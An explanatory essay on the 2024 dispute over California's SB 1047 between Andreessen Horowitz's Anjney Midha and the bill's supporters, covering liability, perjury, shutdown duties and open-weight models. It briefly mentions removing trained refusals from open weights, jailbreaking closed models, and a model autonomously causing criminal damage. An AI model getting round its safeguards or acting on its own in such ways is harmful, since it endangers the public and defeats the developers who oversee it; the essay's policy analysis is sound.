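# Replies by AI safety advocates to Anjney Midha and Andreessen Horowitz on SB 1047 and open-weight models

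## What SB 1047 proposed and why Midha opposed it

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed an amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

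The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, campaigned against SB 1047. Anjney Midha, then one of the firm's general partners, objected to the bill in a podcast on 6 June 2024 and a Q&A published on 19 June. The bill's supporters, many of them from AI safety, replied that a16z had misdescribed it. Most addressed the firm or another of its partners, Martin Casado, rather than Midha by name.

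Much of the dispute was about open weights. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with its leading models, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models with published weights are called "open-weight", though most people in this debate said "open source".

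The most common way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis of the bill, cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It compared these with OpenAI guidance suggesting that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one for every 65 million in the training data, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

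### The bill in June 2024

When Midha's podcast and Q&A appeared, the current version of the bill was the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied only to a "covered model", whose training had to take more than 10^26 operations and use computing that cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, by the developer's own reasonable estimate. These operations are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation on real numbers. The total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. The committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing threshold.

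The dangers in view were of a particular size. The text called them critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and that injured people or stole or harmed property
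- other grave threats to public safety of comparable severity

A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of these harms and the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a model of that class. The capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure the weights against theft, build the means to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, taking account of official guidance and industry practice. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and account for how later modification might affect the model. It also had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or else that the safeguards would prevent unreasonable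 risk from it. Reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but the bill did not define it further.

After training a model, the developer had to test it. Before release, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from using the model to cause a critical harm, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, a senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. A developer could avoid most of these requirements through a "limited duty exemption" by certifying, also under penalty of perjury, that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

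Two definitions mattered most for open weights. "Full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch, meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator. A "derivative model" was a copy of the original, modified or not, or a combination of it with other software. A copy no longer counted as a derivative if it was fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original, or about 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model just over the bill's threshold. The original developer's safeguards also had to cover derivatives.

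The state attorney general would enforce the bill and could bring civil actions. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the cost threshold. It could also award damages to people harmed. It could issue an injunction, including an order to delete the model, only after injury, theft or damage to property, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, review the certifications and charge developers fees to cover its costs, but it could not bring cases.

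The committee heard the bill on 18 June, the day before a16z published the Q&A, and its amendments changed several of these terms. They removed the limited duty exemption, replaced the phrase "hazardous capability" with the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and limited the duty to shut down derivatives to those the developer controlled.

### The parties

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office described it as a set of basic precautions for a handful of very large developers, and said it was needed because Congress was paralysed (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*).

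The bill had three co-sponsors, outside organisations that helped draft and promote it: Encode Justice, Economic Security California, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a research nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener had published a statement of intent and then looked for groups to help turn it into detailed legislation.

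Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. According to Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, he was also an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools. Pirate Wires, in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, suggested that those tools might supply the audit data the bill would call for.

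Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, had no part in sponsoring the bill but defended it at length. Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* appeared in May 2024, before Midha's podcast, so it answers earlier critics. It also pointed out two drafting flaws. The 5 June version of the bill fixed both, largely as Mowshowitz had proposed.

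Midha also had an interest in the matter. He joined a16z in 2023 and co-wrote the post announcing the firm's investment in Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights. By February 2025 he sat on Mistral's board, as Sifted noted in *A16z’s Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025). He also invested his own money in Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, according to a16z's profile *Anjney Midha*.

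### Midha's case

In the podcast *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), Derrick Harris, an editor at a16z, interviewed Midha, a colleague at the firm. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) is the edited transcript, and it includes statements that are not Midha's. Its unsigned introduction includes a warning that a developer who misrepresented a model to the Frontier Model Division could go to jail for perjury. Harris said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". He also claimed that Apple's Macintosh G4, a desktop computer he dated to the 1990s, would have counted as a national security threat by the bill's measure. Midha disputed neither remark and built on both.

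Midha argued that AI models are neutral and "no different than databases or other tools" that help people express themselves more efficiently. He said criminals may use them to attack faster and on a larger scale, but that the attacks are familiar ones: deepfakes, misinformation, and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). He thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction and theoretical".

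If that is right, the law should target people who misuse the tool, and the state should focus on defence. Midha wanted the armed forces and law enforcement to have AI good enough to match the speed of AI-assisted attacks. On this view, a law that slowed AI development would also slow defensive tools, while hostile countries kept developing AI. He described this as America waging asymmetric warfare against itself.

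The bill put the burden on the developer instead, and Midha thought no developer could meet it. In his account, a developer had to prove that a model "can't possibly be used" for any of the harms the bill listed. He also found the bill's definitions vague and open to interpretation (the list of harms ends with other threats "of comparable severity", which invites that complaint). He asked, "How can a developer prove a negative, especially when the goalposts keep moving?" No test can cover everything future users might attempt, and new techniques may appear after a model has passed.

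His second complaint about liability was moral. He read the bill as holding developers responsible for any misuse of their models, even by someone who had fine-tuned or otherwise modified them, and compared this to making a car manufacturer pay for every accident caused by a driver who had altered the car. He said no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the field, and that they would move abroad or go underground instead.

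This objection is strongest for open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off, but it can't do this with people who run published weights themselves. The 5 June text nevertheless called for safeguards from the original developer that covered derivative models, including those fine-tuned by strangers. A cautious lawyer might well advise such a company not to publish the weights. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, similarly told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that liability for downstream uses beyond a developer's control would impede open-source release.

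Midha also objected to how the bill determined which developers it covered, calling any fixed FLOP count "completely flawed" as a trigger for regulation. He compared training compute to the amount of steel in a car, which distinguishes a truck from a sedan but reveals little about what either can do. He argued that because computing was getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient, models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOPs would soon match those trained with that much. He concluded that the threshold would come to cover many models beyond those of the technology giants, and would hurt startups.

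The $100 million test did not reassure Midha either. He said nobody had settled what belongs in the cost of training a model. It was unclear whether to count researchers' salaries, data purchases, failed training runs, or the human feedback that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. It was also unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes another company's model would have to include the cost of the original. He argued that large companies, unlike small ones, have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape the answers to their advantage. He therefore called the bill a regressive tax on innovation and "blatant regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the dominant firms. He predicted that most startups would have to relocate and that the legal risk would crush open-source AI research in the United States.

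He thought this would damage the open sharing of work that had produced modern AI. Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and OpenAI built on it. When Mistral or Facebook releases weights, startups can build on models they could never have paid to develop themselves. The a16z announcement of the Mistral investment, which Midha co-wrote, had also argued that no single engineering team can foresee every user's needs or find every bug, whereas a community with access to the software can test, attack and repair it, as communities had done with the Linux operating system and the programming language Python. By that reasoning, openness makes AI safer as well as cheaper.

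Asked how he would regulate AI, Midha said, "There should be zero liability at the model layer." He wanted lawmakers to target misuse and malicious users and leave models and infrastructure alone. He also wanted them to put AI security, by which he meant defence against actual attacks, ahead of AI safety, and to accelerate open source, including joint work with American allies. The bill existed to place duties on the people who build models, so no change to the thresholds or the wording of the protocol would have met his demand for zero liability. Midha urged listeners to read the bill, then call their Assembly members and ask for a no vote.

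Wiener replied to a16z in a public letter dated 1 July 2024, and others joined the argument on both sides. They disagreed about what the bill required of developers, whether anyone could release open weights under it, and whether its thresholds made sense.

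## Whether the bill threatened developers with jail, impossible proof and new liability

Wiener's public letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered both Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, had organised its own open letter against the bill. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed it. Because Wiener answered the two firms together, readers can easily attribute one firm's words to the other.

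a16z's letter of 2 August 2024, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener point by point. By then the bill had changed twice. Midha's Q&A appeared while the 5 June text was current, Wiener wrote under a text of 20 June, and Ramaswamy wrote under one of 3 July.

### Jail

Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false. He wrote that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so it does not include good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model, or harm the model later causes.

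Harris, who interviewed Midha, said that developers would in some cases face criminal liability. In his letter, Wiener also called this remark misleading, quoting it as a16z's. Read narrowly, the remark is true, because the state could have prosecuted an officer who lied in a sworn certificate.

Midha then went further than Harris, condemning the idea of "civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad". Under the 5 June text, a developer might have had to pay for a stranger's misuse of its model, but would not have been criminally liable for it. Wiener's letter doesn't mention Midha's remark, though the remark is the a16z statement closest to Y Combinator's error.

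Under the 5 June text, a developer that wrongly claimed the limited duty exemption in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and took the model out of operation until it met the bill's other requirements. The 20 June amendments removed both the exemption and this protection, leaving developers subject to the general law of perjury.

Perjury law is also fairly lenient. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that a California prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the statement was false, and that charges are rare and convictions rarer because intent is hard to prove. Mowshowitz had made the same point in May, estimating that there are a few hundred perjury prosecutions a year, for blatant lies rather than mistakes on a form.

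Ramaswamy conceded most of this. The letter added only that California's test is wilfulness, which means being willing to do the act and knowing the relevant facts. The letter's main objection was to what officers would have to swear to. The certificate had to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Nobody has a reliable way of measuring either. An officer who left out a remote disaster might worry that a prosecutor would call the omission a lie. Lawyers would therefore advise listing every conceivable risk, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. Ramaswamy cited research on financial reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

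Wiener's reply does not answer this objection, because people do change their behaviour to avoid charges that would probably fail. Brookings also reports a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. But the objection is much narrower than Midha's claim, and an officer who believed an estimate has not committed perjury, even if it turns out to be badly wrong.

Ramaswamy also got the timing wrong. He complained that developers would have to swear to risks "even before those products are made commercially available", but under the 3 July text they would have had up to 30 days after release to submit their first certificate.

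The Legislature removed the perjury provision in August. In 2025, it addressed the fear of punishment for honest mistakes in another bill, SB 53. That bill banned false or misleading statements, but amendments described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

### Proof that a model is safe

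The bill's published text required "reasonable assurance" from developers, and expressly not certainty, so Midha was wrong to claim that they had to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for harm.

That wording was new, however. The California Legislature's marked-up text shows that until 5 June, a developer seeking the limited duty exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Midha's phrase is closer to the old wording, although that also included "reasonably". The podcast came out a day after the change, so he may have been working from the earlier text. The Q&A came out two weeks later and discusses the $100 million test, which was added in the same amendments, but a16z left the sentence about proof uncorrected.

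The June bill's limited duty exemption did require something nearly impossible of developers who claimed it before training, because they had to give assurances about a model that did not yet exist. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint when it proposed abolishing the exemption. But the Chamber went too far in concluding that the rule would prevent the training of frontier models altogether, because a developer without the exemption could write a safety protocol and start training.

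Wiener gave his fullest answer about proof in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a podcast published on 5 August. He said the bill required developers to test for a real risk of catastrophe and, if they found one, to take reasonable steps to reduce it, but did not require anyone to guarantee that a model was harmless. "Life is about risk", he added, and trying to eliminate it can itself do harm. He also pointed out that the large labs had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do this kind of testing.

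Kevin Frazier, the law professor interviewing him, then asked how the developer of an open model could give reasonable assurance that a criminal abroad would not modify it and cause a critical harm. Wiener said he was not a technologist. He mentioned red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and said Meta claimed to be doing this.

This reply is weak because it shows that companies test their models, but not that any test can support an assurance about a model after strangers have changed it. The Assembly committee, which strongly favoured the bill, had the same doubt. It noted that the original developer would be responsible for a model's safety even after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computing power, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Midha was wrong about the bill's standard, but his complaint was stronger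 for open-weight models.

Instead of repeating the claim about proof, Ramaswamy argued in a16z's August letter that the standard was vague, because the bill said only what "reasonable assurance" did not mean. Courts might eventually define the term, but until then developers would have to guess, in a field with no standard tests for safety. Ramaswamy added that vague laws, especially those with criminal penalties, may be unconstitutional.

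He was mostly right about the text. The bill did offer some help elsewhere, by telling the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance and draft model jury instructions. In the committee's June version, those instructions had to account for how rigorous a developer's protocol was compared with those of similar developers. But the guidance would have come later, and the state's Judicial Council was free to reject the instructions. Brookings, which was otherwise critical of the bill's opponents, also found "reasonable assurance" less settled than "reasonable care", a standard backed by hundreds of years of precedent.

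### New liability

Developers did not have the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha demanded even before SB 1047. As Wiener replied, people they wrongfully harmed could already sue them under tort law. Tort law covers developers of any size and lets any injured person sue, whereas under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue, and only over the largest models. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly told Rodriguez, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the common law has no rule that "If the harm is caused by a computer, then you're off the hook." He thought software companies had generalised from special protections such as Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

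This is a good reply to Midha's car analogy, which implied that makers of AI models normally bear no responsibility for what others do with them. But it doesn't show that the bill created no new liability. The bill's duties applied in addition to existing law, so the attorney general could have sued a developer, as could anyone who already had grounds to sue.

Wiener also misdescribed when the attorney general could act, a serious mistake in a letter meant to correct other people's errors. He said the attorney general could act "if and only if" a developer failed to test a model or reduce its risks, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The 20 June text, whose deleted passages are still visible in the California Legislature's 3 July version, required actual or imminent harm for an order to delete a model, but not for civil penalties. From 2026, a company that ignored its own safety protocol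 could have owed a penalty even if nobody was hurt. Brookings confirms that, until the August amendments, the bill would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

Ramaswamy listed these penalties among the bill's new liabilities, along with the duties they would enforce: cybersecurity protections, a detailed testing protocol, annual reviews and, from 2028, an outside audit. The letter also warned that competitors might use public records requests to obtain confidential information from the filings, and that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if a court shut it down.

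Ramaswamy's argument about existing law is weaker. Ramaswamy argued that tort liability for software is limited in practice because developers usually have contracts with their users, and California courts often bar negligence claims between parties to a contract for "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. But victims of a chemical weapon or an attack on a power grid would mostly have no contract with the developer, and many would have suffered injury or damage to property. The rule would therefore give developers little protection from liability for the harms SB 1047 was about.

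The 3 July amendments, published two days after Wiener's letter, would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or passed it to a customer. Developers can sometimes use contracts to avoid ordinary claims, but they could not have avoided the new penalties that way. a16z was right that the bill added to developers' liability, though existing liability was broader, as Wiener said.

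### Licensing and leaving California

Wiener wrote that developers would not need a licence or government permission to train or release a model. Neither Midha's Q&A nor a16z's August letter had described the bill as a licensing scheme, but the accusation was common enough for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to deny it as well.

Wiener's denial was slightly oversimplified when he made it. The 20 June text would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a private auditor before releasing a covered model. The auditor would have needed accreditation from the Frontier Model Division. This was not a government licence, but it might have affected a company waiting to release a model in much the same way. The 3 July amendments dropped the certificate and kept a yearly audit, which developers did not have to pass before release.

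Like Midha, Y Combinator predicted that companies would leave California. It argued that those outside the state would escape the bill's burden, creating "a massive incentive" to leave. Wiener answered that moving would not exempt them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, just as the state's data privacy law did, and that no serious AI company would give up the world's fifth-largest economy.

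Ramaswamy correctly replied that the bill contained no such test. Wiener was describing what he intended. In the 3 July text, a developer was a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, wherever that person was, and neither this definition nor the list of duties mentioned doing business in California.

The effect of the omission is less clear. Ramaswamy relied on a presumption that state laws apply only within the state, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. But a court might well have treated offering a model to Californians as conduct inside the state. One more sentence in the bill would have settled how far it reached. The same letter also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it violated the US Constitution. Lawyers are entitled to argue in the alternative, but this objection fits poorly with the claim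 that companies could escape the bill by moving to another state.

Wiener recalled that opponents of the 2018 privacy law had also predicted that companies would leave California, and had been wrong. Ramaswamy countered that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. Neither side's evidence separates the effect of regulation from other reasons companies move, such as housing prices.

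Ramaswamy's better example was Europe, where Meta and Apple had said they would hold back some AI products because of EU rules. House Science Committee Democrats raised the same example with Wiener, warning that companies might simply not release models in California. This risk remains even if Wiener's reading of the bill was right, since a company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and withhold a product from Californians. Withholding a model would be harder if its weights were published, because people can copy them across state lines.

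### Charges of dishonesty and self-interest

Some of the bill's supporters thought a16z was lying. In *Lies and deception*, the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely accused the firm of building its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies" for profit. They singled out the claims that developers had to prove their models could not possibly cause harm and that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. The first claim is Midha's sentence word for word, though they attributed it to the company.

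They also cited a November 2023 open letter to President Biden, in which a16z claimed that the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can fully explain how they reach their outputs, had been "resolved". A leading researcher at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus", and Martin Casado of a16z later retracted it. According to Hashim and Lovely, Casado nevertheless kept the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page. He and the firm did not respond to their request for comment.

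All this, along with the uncorrected Q&A, is good evidence of carelessness about facts, but it doesn't show that Midha knew his statement about proof was false. Hashim and Lovely made one unfair complaint, that a16z had mentioned criminal liability without explaining that it applied only to people who lie to the government. The Q&A's introduction had tied the threat of jail to misrepresentation and perjury. Brookings was more careful, calling several of the opponents' claims false and attributing the jail claim to Y Combinator without accusing anyone of deliberate deceit.

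A few days after his July letter, Wiener told Fortune's Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". On the Lawfare podcast with Frazier, he said that some people at a16z kept telling developers the bill would send them to prison. He contrasted the firm with Anthropic, GitHub and even Meta, which had all discussed changes with him, and said a16z preferred "to put a bunch of stuff on Twitter". Ramaswamy's letter, dated three days before the podcast appeared, did discuss the bill's text in detail and urged Wiener to reconsider the perjury provision, but proposed no alternative wording.

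Each side also accused the other of acting for money. Wiener answered Midha's charge of regulatory capture by saying that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be strange if they expected to benefit from it. OpenAI opposed it too, and Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. The big companies' opposition is strong evidence against the idea that they designed SB 1047 for their own advantage. It doesn't refute Midha's other argument, that legal costs weigh more heavily on small firms, because a rule can entrench large companies even if they never wanted it. The strength of that argument depends on whether the bill would have applied to small firms at all.

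a16z's own interest was plain. Ramaswamy's letter stated that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers, and offered this as a source of insight. Others were less open about the connection. Hashim and Lovely pointed out that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, had attacked the bill in Fortune without disclosing that a16z had invested in her company.

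The accusation against Hendrycks was that the bill would create customers for his company, Gray Swan, and the bill's text gave this some basis. Outside audits were optional in early June, but the 20 June amendments made them compulsory from 2028, which would have increased demand for testing tools. However, the committee's analysis describes compulsory auditing as the committee's own amendment, and the fact that Hendrycks might have gained from the bill is not evidence that this was his motive. In July 2024 he announced that he was giving up his equity in Gray Swan and would keep advising it without pay, and he challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to do the same.

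## Whether open weights can be released responsibly when they cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can patch the flaw, watch for people exploiting it, ban them, or take the model offline. After publishing the weights, it can only release a better version and ask people to switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

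The safeguards may not last either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away, usually at little cost. In the May 2024 Q&A, Mowshowitz told developers of open-weight models to assume that a malicious user will first remove the safety measures. He thought a plan that relies on refusals would therefore fail, and that a plan that relies on leaving a small body of dangerous material out of the training data would fail too.

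If open weights cannot be recalled, a developer loses control of a model by publishing it, so any judgement about its safety has to come first. Mowshowitz used the same reasoning against John Pressman, who had suggested that a regulator weigh a model's benefits against its harms, as the Federal Trade Commission does with products already on sale. Mowshowitz was open to a cost-benefit test, but only before release, because a regulator that later decides publishing was a mistake can no longer order anything useful.

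Mowshowitz stated one limit of the argument. Users can reliably jailbreak closed models too, using prompts to get around their safeguards, so a closed developer should also test on the assumption that the safeguards will fail. However, a closed developer can still respond when they do. The argument also does not settle how dangerous a model must be before nobody should publish it.

### Punishing misuse instead

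Midha wanted the law to target malicious users rather than models. In its August letter, a16z added that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or bioweapons, or to carry out large cyberattacks, so another law aimed at the same harms would bring little benefit.

Other critics made comparisons like Midha's modified car. *Blenders Versus Bombs* pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* imagined a 1984 law that held computer makers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Both comparisons overstate the bill, since a developer that met its duties would not have owed a penalty merely because someone misused its model. But they raise a real difficulty, because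 the maker of a general-purpose tool can't foresee most of its uses.

Mowshowitz answered the case for use-based rules in a post on Newsom's veto. He argued that it is pointless to tell hackers, terrorists or rival governments what they may not do with a model if they already have it and nobody can enforce the ban. "You can't take the model back once that happens", he wrote. He also predicted that use-based rules would cost industry more than SB 1047 would have, because businesses deploying AI would have to prevent it from doing an ever-growing list of things, most of them unrelated to catastrophe.

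That prediction is speculative, but the point about enforcement is strong for the harms the bill listed. Criminal law deters many people, and for fraud or deepfakes it may be enough to catch some offenders afterwards. It is much less useful against a foreign government or someone willing to die in an attack.

### The shutdown requirement

Opponents said open-weight developers could never comply with the bill's "kill switch" requirement. House Science Committee Democrats repeated the claim in August, warning that developers would have to add kill switches to their systems. Wiener had already written in July that the requirement covered only models in the developer's control, and that he believed it had never applied to derivatives the developer did not control.

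The Legislature changed the definition of "full shutdown" three times between May and August 2024. In the version Mowshowitz quoted in May, it meant stopping all copies of a model on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Mowshowitz took this to exempt copies that strangers had downloaded, but the text did not specify which person, so opponents' fear that it covered those copies was reasonable at that stage.

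The 5 June text named the developer and the operators of computing clusters, which on its own would still have covered a stranger's copy running on a rented cloud cluster. The Assembly committee's analysis reproduces a second clause that excluded models obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. The standard licence on published weights fits that description. But the wording was awkward, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

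The committee then rewrote the definition as three items: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. a16z noticed that the words about control appeared only in the third item, and concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, whoever held it. The list supports that conclusion if read alone, but the same text defined a derivative to include "an unmodified copy of a covered model", so a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control. Wiener's reading was better, though he was wrong to call the new wording "crystal clear". The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item.

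a16z had two further objections. It said developers would have to build kill switches into all their models, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered, and that hackers could exploit the switches as they exploit backdoors in encryption. The first is unconvincing, since a company about to spend $100 million on computing has a budget. As for the second, the committee had written its definition so that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, leaving the model itself untouched.

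Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, confirmed that a developer would have no duty to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes this as a special exemption for open models and warns that nobody would be able to stop one in an emergency. Since open models could not be shut down after release, the bill's protection against a dangerous one had to come almost entirely from the duties that applied before release.

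### Who answers for a modified model

Midha's comparison with a modified car would have been fair in the spring, when the bill set no limit on the changes to a model for which its original developer was responsible. Mowshowitz gave the example of a company that trains a large Llama model from Meta with far more computing than Meta had used and produces something much more capable. Read literally, the bill made Meta responsible for the result. One critic suggested that a developer could not even safely publish untrained weights.

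Mowshowitz proposed dividing responsibility for a modified model according to how much the modification cost, and Hendrycks had suggested something similar. Under this proposal, a person whose modification costs about as much as the original training is responsible for the result, because that person did most of the work. The original developer is responsible if the modification costs almost nothing, since the developer had already supplied nearly everything a criminal needed. Another critic, Nick Moran, had compared the rule to banning blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in them. Mowshowitz replied that writing the words is nearly all the work of making a dangerous book, whereas a cheap fine-tune adds very little to a model.

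The cost test improves on Midha's analogy, but cost is an imperfect guide to who created a danger. Someone who does a small fine-tune might supply rare and secret knowledge, and so contribute more than the computing bill suggests. To address this, Mowshowitz also asked whether the fine-tuned model helped the criminal substantially more than the documents used to train it would have done alone.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised to protect open-source developers from liability for heavily fine-tuned models. By August, the bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model.

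Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At about $100 million per 10^26 operations, a rough price in mid-2024, this costs $120 million. A fine-tune at the committee's ratio of one token for every 65 million in the training data uses about 1.8 × 10^18 operations and costs less than $2, if each token takes the same computing in both cases. A stranger who did this would have had no duties under the bill, and the original company would have had to anticipate the fine-tune. A startup that spent $40 million fine-tuning the model with 4 × 10^25 operations would have crossed both limits and become responsible for the new model. If it had spent $20 million on 2 × 10^25 operations, the original company would have remained responsible, even though the startup had spent a sixth of the original cost changing the model.

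a16z misread this arrangement when it said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a person who made a small modification was not one. But the firm correctly pointed out that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so falling prices could have brought in cheaper and cheaper projects. The $10 million floor fixed that.

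The cost floor also introduced what looks like a drafting mistake, which was still in the bill when it reached the governor. The final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as one made with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" *exceeds* $10 million. Taken literally, this leaves out the $2 fine-tune, the case the advocates cared about most. Mowshowitz's guide and the supporters' unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* both treated cheap fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility. A court might have done the same, because the safety protocol had to explain how the developer tested for risks from later modifications, whatever their cost.

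### Would companies have stopped publishing weights?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the most careful case that SB 1047 might prevent open releases of the largest models, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (late July 2024). Lee accepted that Wiener had narrowed the bill and that some critics were attacking provisions it no longer contained. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too few for the bill to cover it. But the bill might well cover Meta's next generation, and the company would then have to give reasonable assurance about versions of its model that other people had modified. Lee thought the only way to comply might be to not publish the weights.

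Mowshowitz did not dispute this when Lee asked him about it. If the bill stopped such releases, he said, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." The May Q&A had already acknowledged that the bill might one day in effect cap the capabilities of open models but not closed ones. This is more candid than Wiener's assurance that the bill would do "nothing to stifle" open-source development, and hard to reconcile with it. Wiener was describing what the text prohibited, while Mowshowitz was describing what a prudent company would do if it could not make a dangerous model safe.

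Lee thought the answer depended on how dangerous the models were. According to Lee, Hendrycks put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years at 80 per cent. If he is right, restricting open weights is obviously sensible, but it is less obviously so for ordinary risks. A criminal can turn a truck into a bomb, but a law requiring manufacturers to certify that this could not happen would in effect ban trucks. Language models will probably help with cyberattacks, but they will also help people audit software and find weaknesses before attackers do. Lee could not tell whether the bill would have let Meta defend a release by pointing to these benefits, and expected Meta's lawyers to advise against the risk.

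The August amendments weakened this objection without removing it. They replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, under which courts can weigh the usefulness of an activity against its risks. Whether a developer had taken enough care would also depend partly on the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. Meta would have had a much better defence than under the July text, but it would still have had to make that defence in court after a disaster.

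Fewer open releases would have mostly hurt people who could not train large models themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Y Combinator event that open weights let more small companies bring ideas to market. Lee predicted a market split between strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open AI, supported the bill's goals in a letter to Wiener but asked for changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

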